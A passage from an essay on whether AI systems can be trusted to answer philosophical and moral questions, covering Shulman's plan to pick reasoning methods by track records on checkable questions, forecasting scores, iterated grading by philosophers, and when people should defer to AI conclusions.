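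Bentham's Bulldog expects developers to aim at philosophical ability more directly than evolution did, which would make success more likely. But it is hard to aim at an ability without a good way to measure it. In *AI doing philosophy = AI generating hands?* (2024), Dai compared philosophy to drawing hands, which image generators were notoriously bad at. He thought the problem with hands was solvable, because anyone can spot a hand with six fingers and developers can always take more photographs. Image generators have since become much better at hands. In philosophy, by contrast, people can't easily tell how well an AI is doing, and good examples are hard to produce.

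A commenter asked Dai why AIs wouldn't learn philosophy from the existing literature and human feedback. This suggestion gets some support from the experiment in which a few hundred expert ratings made a model much better at judging critiques. But AIs that learned this way would be gaining philosophical ability from training in philosophy, not by default.

Bentham's Bulldog says that the by-default argument may or may not hold. The essay's main estimate is a chance of about 60% that the world could in principle build AIs that find the right answers to important moral questions, but this estimate covers every method, not just this one.

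### Shulman's proposal

Instead of hoping that good reasoning carries over, developers could try to find out which kinds of reasoning are good. The researcher Carl Shulman has proposed a way to do this, which Bentham's Bulldog calls the "Carl plan". Developers would train several superintelligent AIs to form beliefs in different ways. One AI might give intuitions more weight than another does, or care more about simplicity and less about matching the data. Researchers would see which AIs did best in areas such as mathematics, physical science and forecasting. They would then ask the winners questions that no one can check, and trust the answers. As an argument:

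1. Some ways of forming beliefs do better than others on checkable questions.
2. The ways that do best on checkable questions are also likely to do best on uncheckable ones.
3. So we should trust what AIs that use those ways conclude about uncheckable questions.

Logic tests would be of little use for choosing which AI should do philosophy. Suppose one AI relies on its intuitions about particular cases, and another relies on simple general principles. If asked whether a surgeon may kill one patient to save five, the first would say no and the second would say yes. They would still give identical answers on a logic test, because the premises are supplied and they only have to work out what follows. The test could eliminate an AI that reasons invalidly, but all the others would get full marks, including one that accepted every premise it was given and so would be very bad at philosophy.

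Forecasting is a better test, because forecasters have to decide which evidence to trust. A common measure of their accuracy is the Brier score:

Brier score = (stated probability − outcome)²

A forecast's score is the squared difference between the probability given to an event and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, so lower scores are better. If one AI gives an event an 80% chance, another gives it 60%, and it happens, they score 0.04 and 0.16. Over thousands of forecasts, such scores could show which AI weighs evidence better. But two AIs that differ only in how far they trust their moral intuitions might make the same forecasts.

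This problem affects all checkable questions. For any AI that answers them well, we can imagine another that gives the same answers to them but the opposite answer to every moral question. Their records are identical, so we need a further assumption to prefer the first, perhaps that an AI should reason in the same way about every subject. That assumption may be sensible, but we can't confirm it from the records.

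Bentham's Bulldog recognizes that the second premise could be false. Reasoning about checkable questions may mostly involve finding simple theories that fit the data, while ethics may depend on having the right intuitions. Bentham's Bulldog responds that the plan is about as close as we can get, and that if it fails, it is hard to see what else could assure us that an AI's answers are right.

One commenter at Forethought argues that even if checkable and uncheckable questions differ in relevant ways, we can think about those differences and adjust for them. A reply suggests also testing the AIs on philosophical cases where we are already confident of the answer. The first commenter thinks this would help, but also wants to ask whether the principles the AIs follow are plausible in themselves. We would already need some method for doing philosophy to decide which philosophical answers to mark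 as right.

Philosophers have faced a similar problem without AI. In *Reflective Equilibrium, Analytic Epistemology and the Problem of Cognitive Diversity*, Stich asks how we should choose among different ways of thinking, and argues that we can't do so by reflective equilibrium.

*How to not do decision theory backwards* proposes keeping track records in philosophy. People often feel strongly about what someone should do in a puzzle before they can explain why. If they wrote down these feelings and later found good reasons for most of them, that would be some evidence that the feelings can be trusted. The post suggests that someone could become a "philosophy superforecaster" this way, but it finds no one who defends their verdicts by citing such a record.

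The post also implies a limit to Shulman's plan. Some intuitions aren't predictions, such as the intuition that it is arbitrary to give unequal probabilities to outcomes that are symmetrical in every way. According to the post, it makes no sense to ask how reliable these intuitions are. If that is right, a track record can show how well an AI predicts but not whether its most basic principles are right.

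### Capability and deference

Showing that an AI can do good philosophy doesn't show that people should defer to it, which would mean believing a conclusion because the AI reached it, without being able to assess the argument themselves. Mathematicians can often avoid deferring, because a proof checker lets them accept an AI's theorem without trusting the AI. Philosophers can avoid it too if they can follow the AI's argument and evaluate its premises. Whether to defer becomes a difficult question when the argument is too long or too subtle for anyone to evaluate.

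Bentham's Bulldog describes a gradual way to build AIs that are better at philosophy than people. Human philosophers would grade AIs on how well they reason, not on whether the philosophers agree with their conclusions. Developers would use the grades to produce AIs slightly better than the philosophers, and those AIs would grade the next generation. This requires each grader to recognize better philosophy than it could produce. Readers can often tell that Parfit's work is excellent even if they couldn't match it, but one commenter at Forethought doubts that this is true in general.

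Even if the grading worked, we might not learn from it what to believe. As Bentham's Bulldog admits, the ideal utilitarian might be no better or worse a philosopher than the ideal follower of Kant, who holds that some acts are wrong even when they would produce the best results. Both could deserve top marks for skill, but they would still contradict each other about the surgeon, so their skill wouldn't be a reason to defer to one over the other.

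Agreement between AIs would be more informative if they reached their conclusions independently. Suppose five AIs each have a 70% chance of answering a certain yes-or-no question correctly, and that before we ask them, both answers seem equally likely. If their errors are independent and all five agree, the chance that they are right is:

0.7⁵ ÷ (0.7⁵ + 0.3⁵) ≈ 98.6%

If all five learned the answer from the same books, the chance is still only 70%. Current language models learn from much of the same text, so their agreement about ethics may be better evidence about that text than about ethics.

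An adviser can be worth following without being very reliable. Bentham's Bulldog thinks AIs will probably get closer than people to the right moral answers, even if they don't find them. Someone who is right about certain questions 55% of the time would do better to follow an AI that is right about them 65% of the time. But we can't measure these percentages for open questions, because we don't know the answers.

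Shulman doesn't think capability alone is enough. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that even if AIs can make great advances, society may need to work hard on its ability to trust, verify and test honest AI advice. He added that this ability has to grow faster than AI propaganda and other uses of AI that leave people more confused. Dai warns that AIs could give different people very different answers about philosophy. A person who consults only one AI might never find out.

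People may not be able to avoid the problem by doing all the philosophy themselves. Carlsmith, in *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy* (2026), expects AIs to face philosophical questions that humans can't answer for them. Dai thinks that if AI speeds up technology, it will create urgent philosophical questions about how to use that technology. When there is more AI-written philosophy than anyone can read in time, many people will be tempted to let AIs draw the conclusions.

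Mistakes about whom to trust could also be hard to reverse. In *Project ideas*, Finnveden worries that people might lock in poorly considered views and then lack the good judgment to switch to better ones. He thinks the danger is greatest where there are few objective standards of correctness, as in ethics and several other areas of philosophy.
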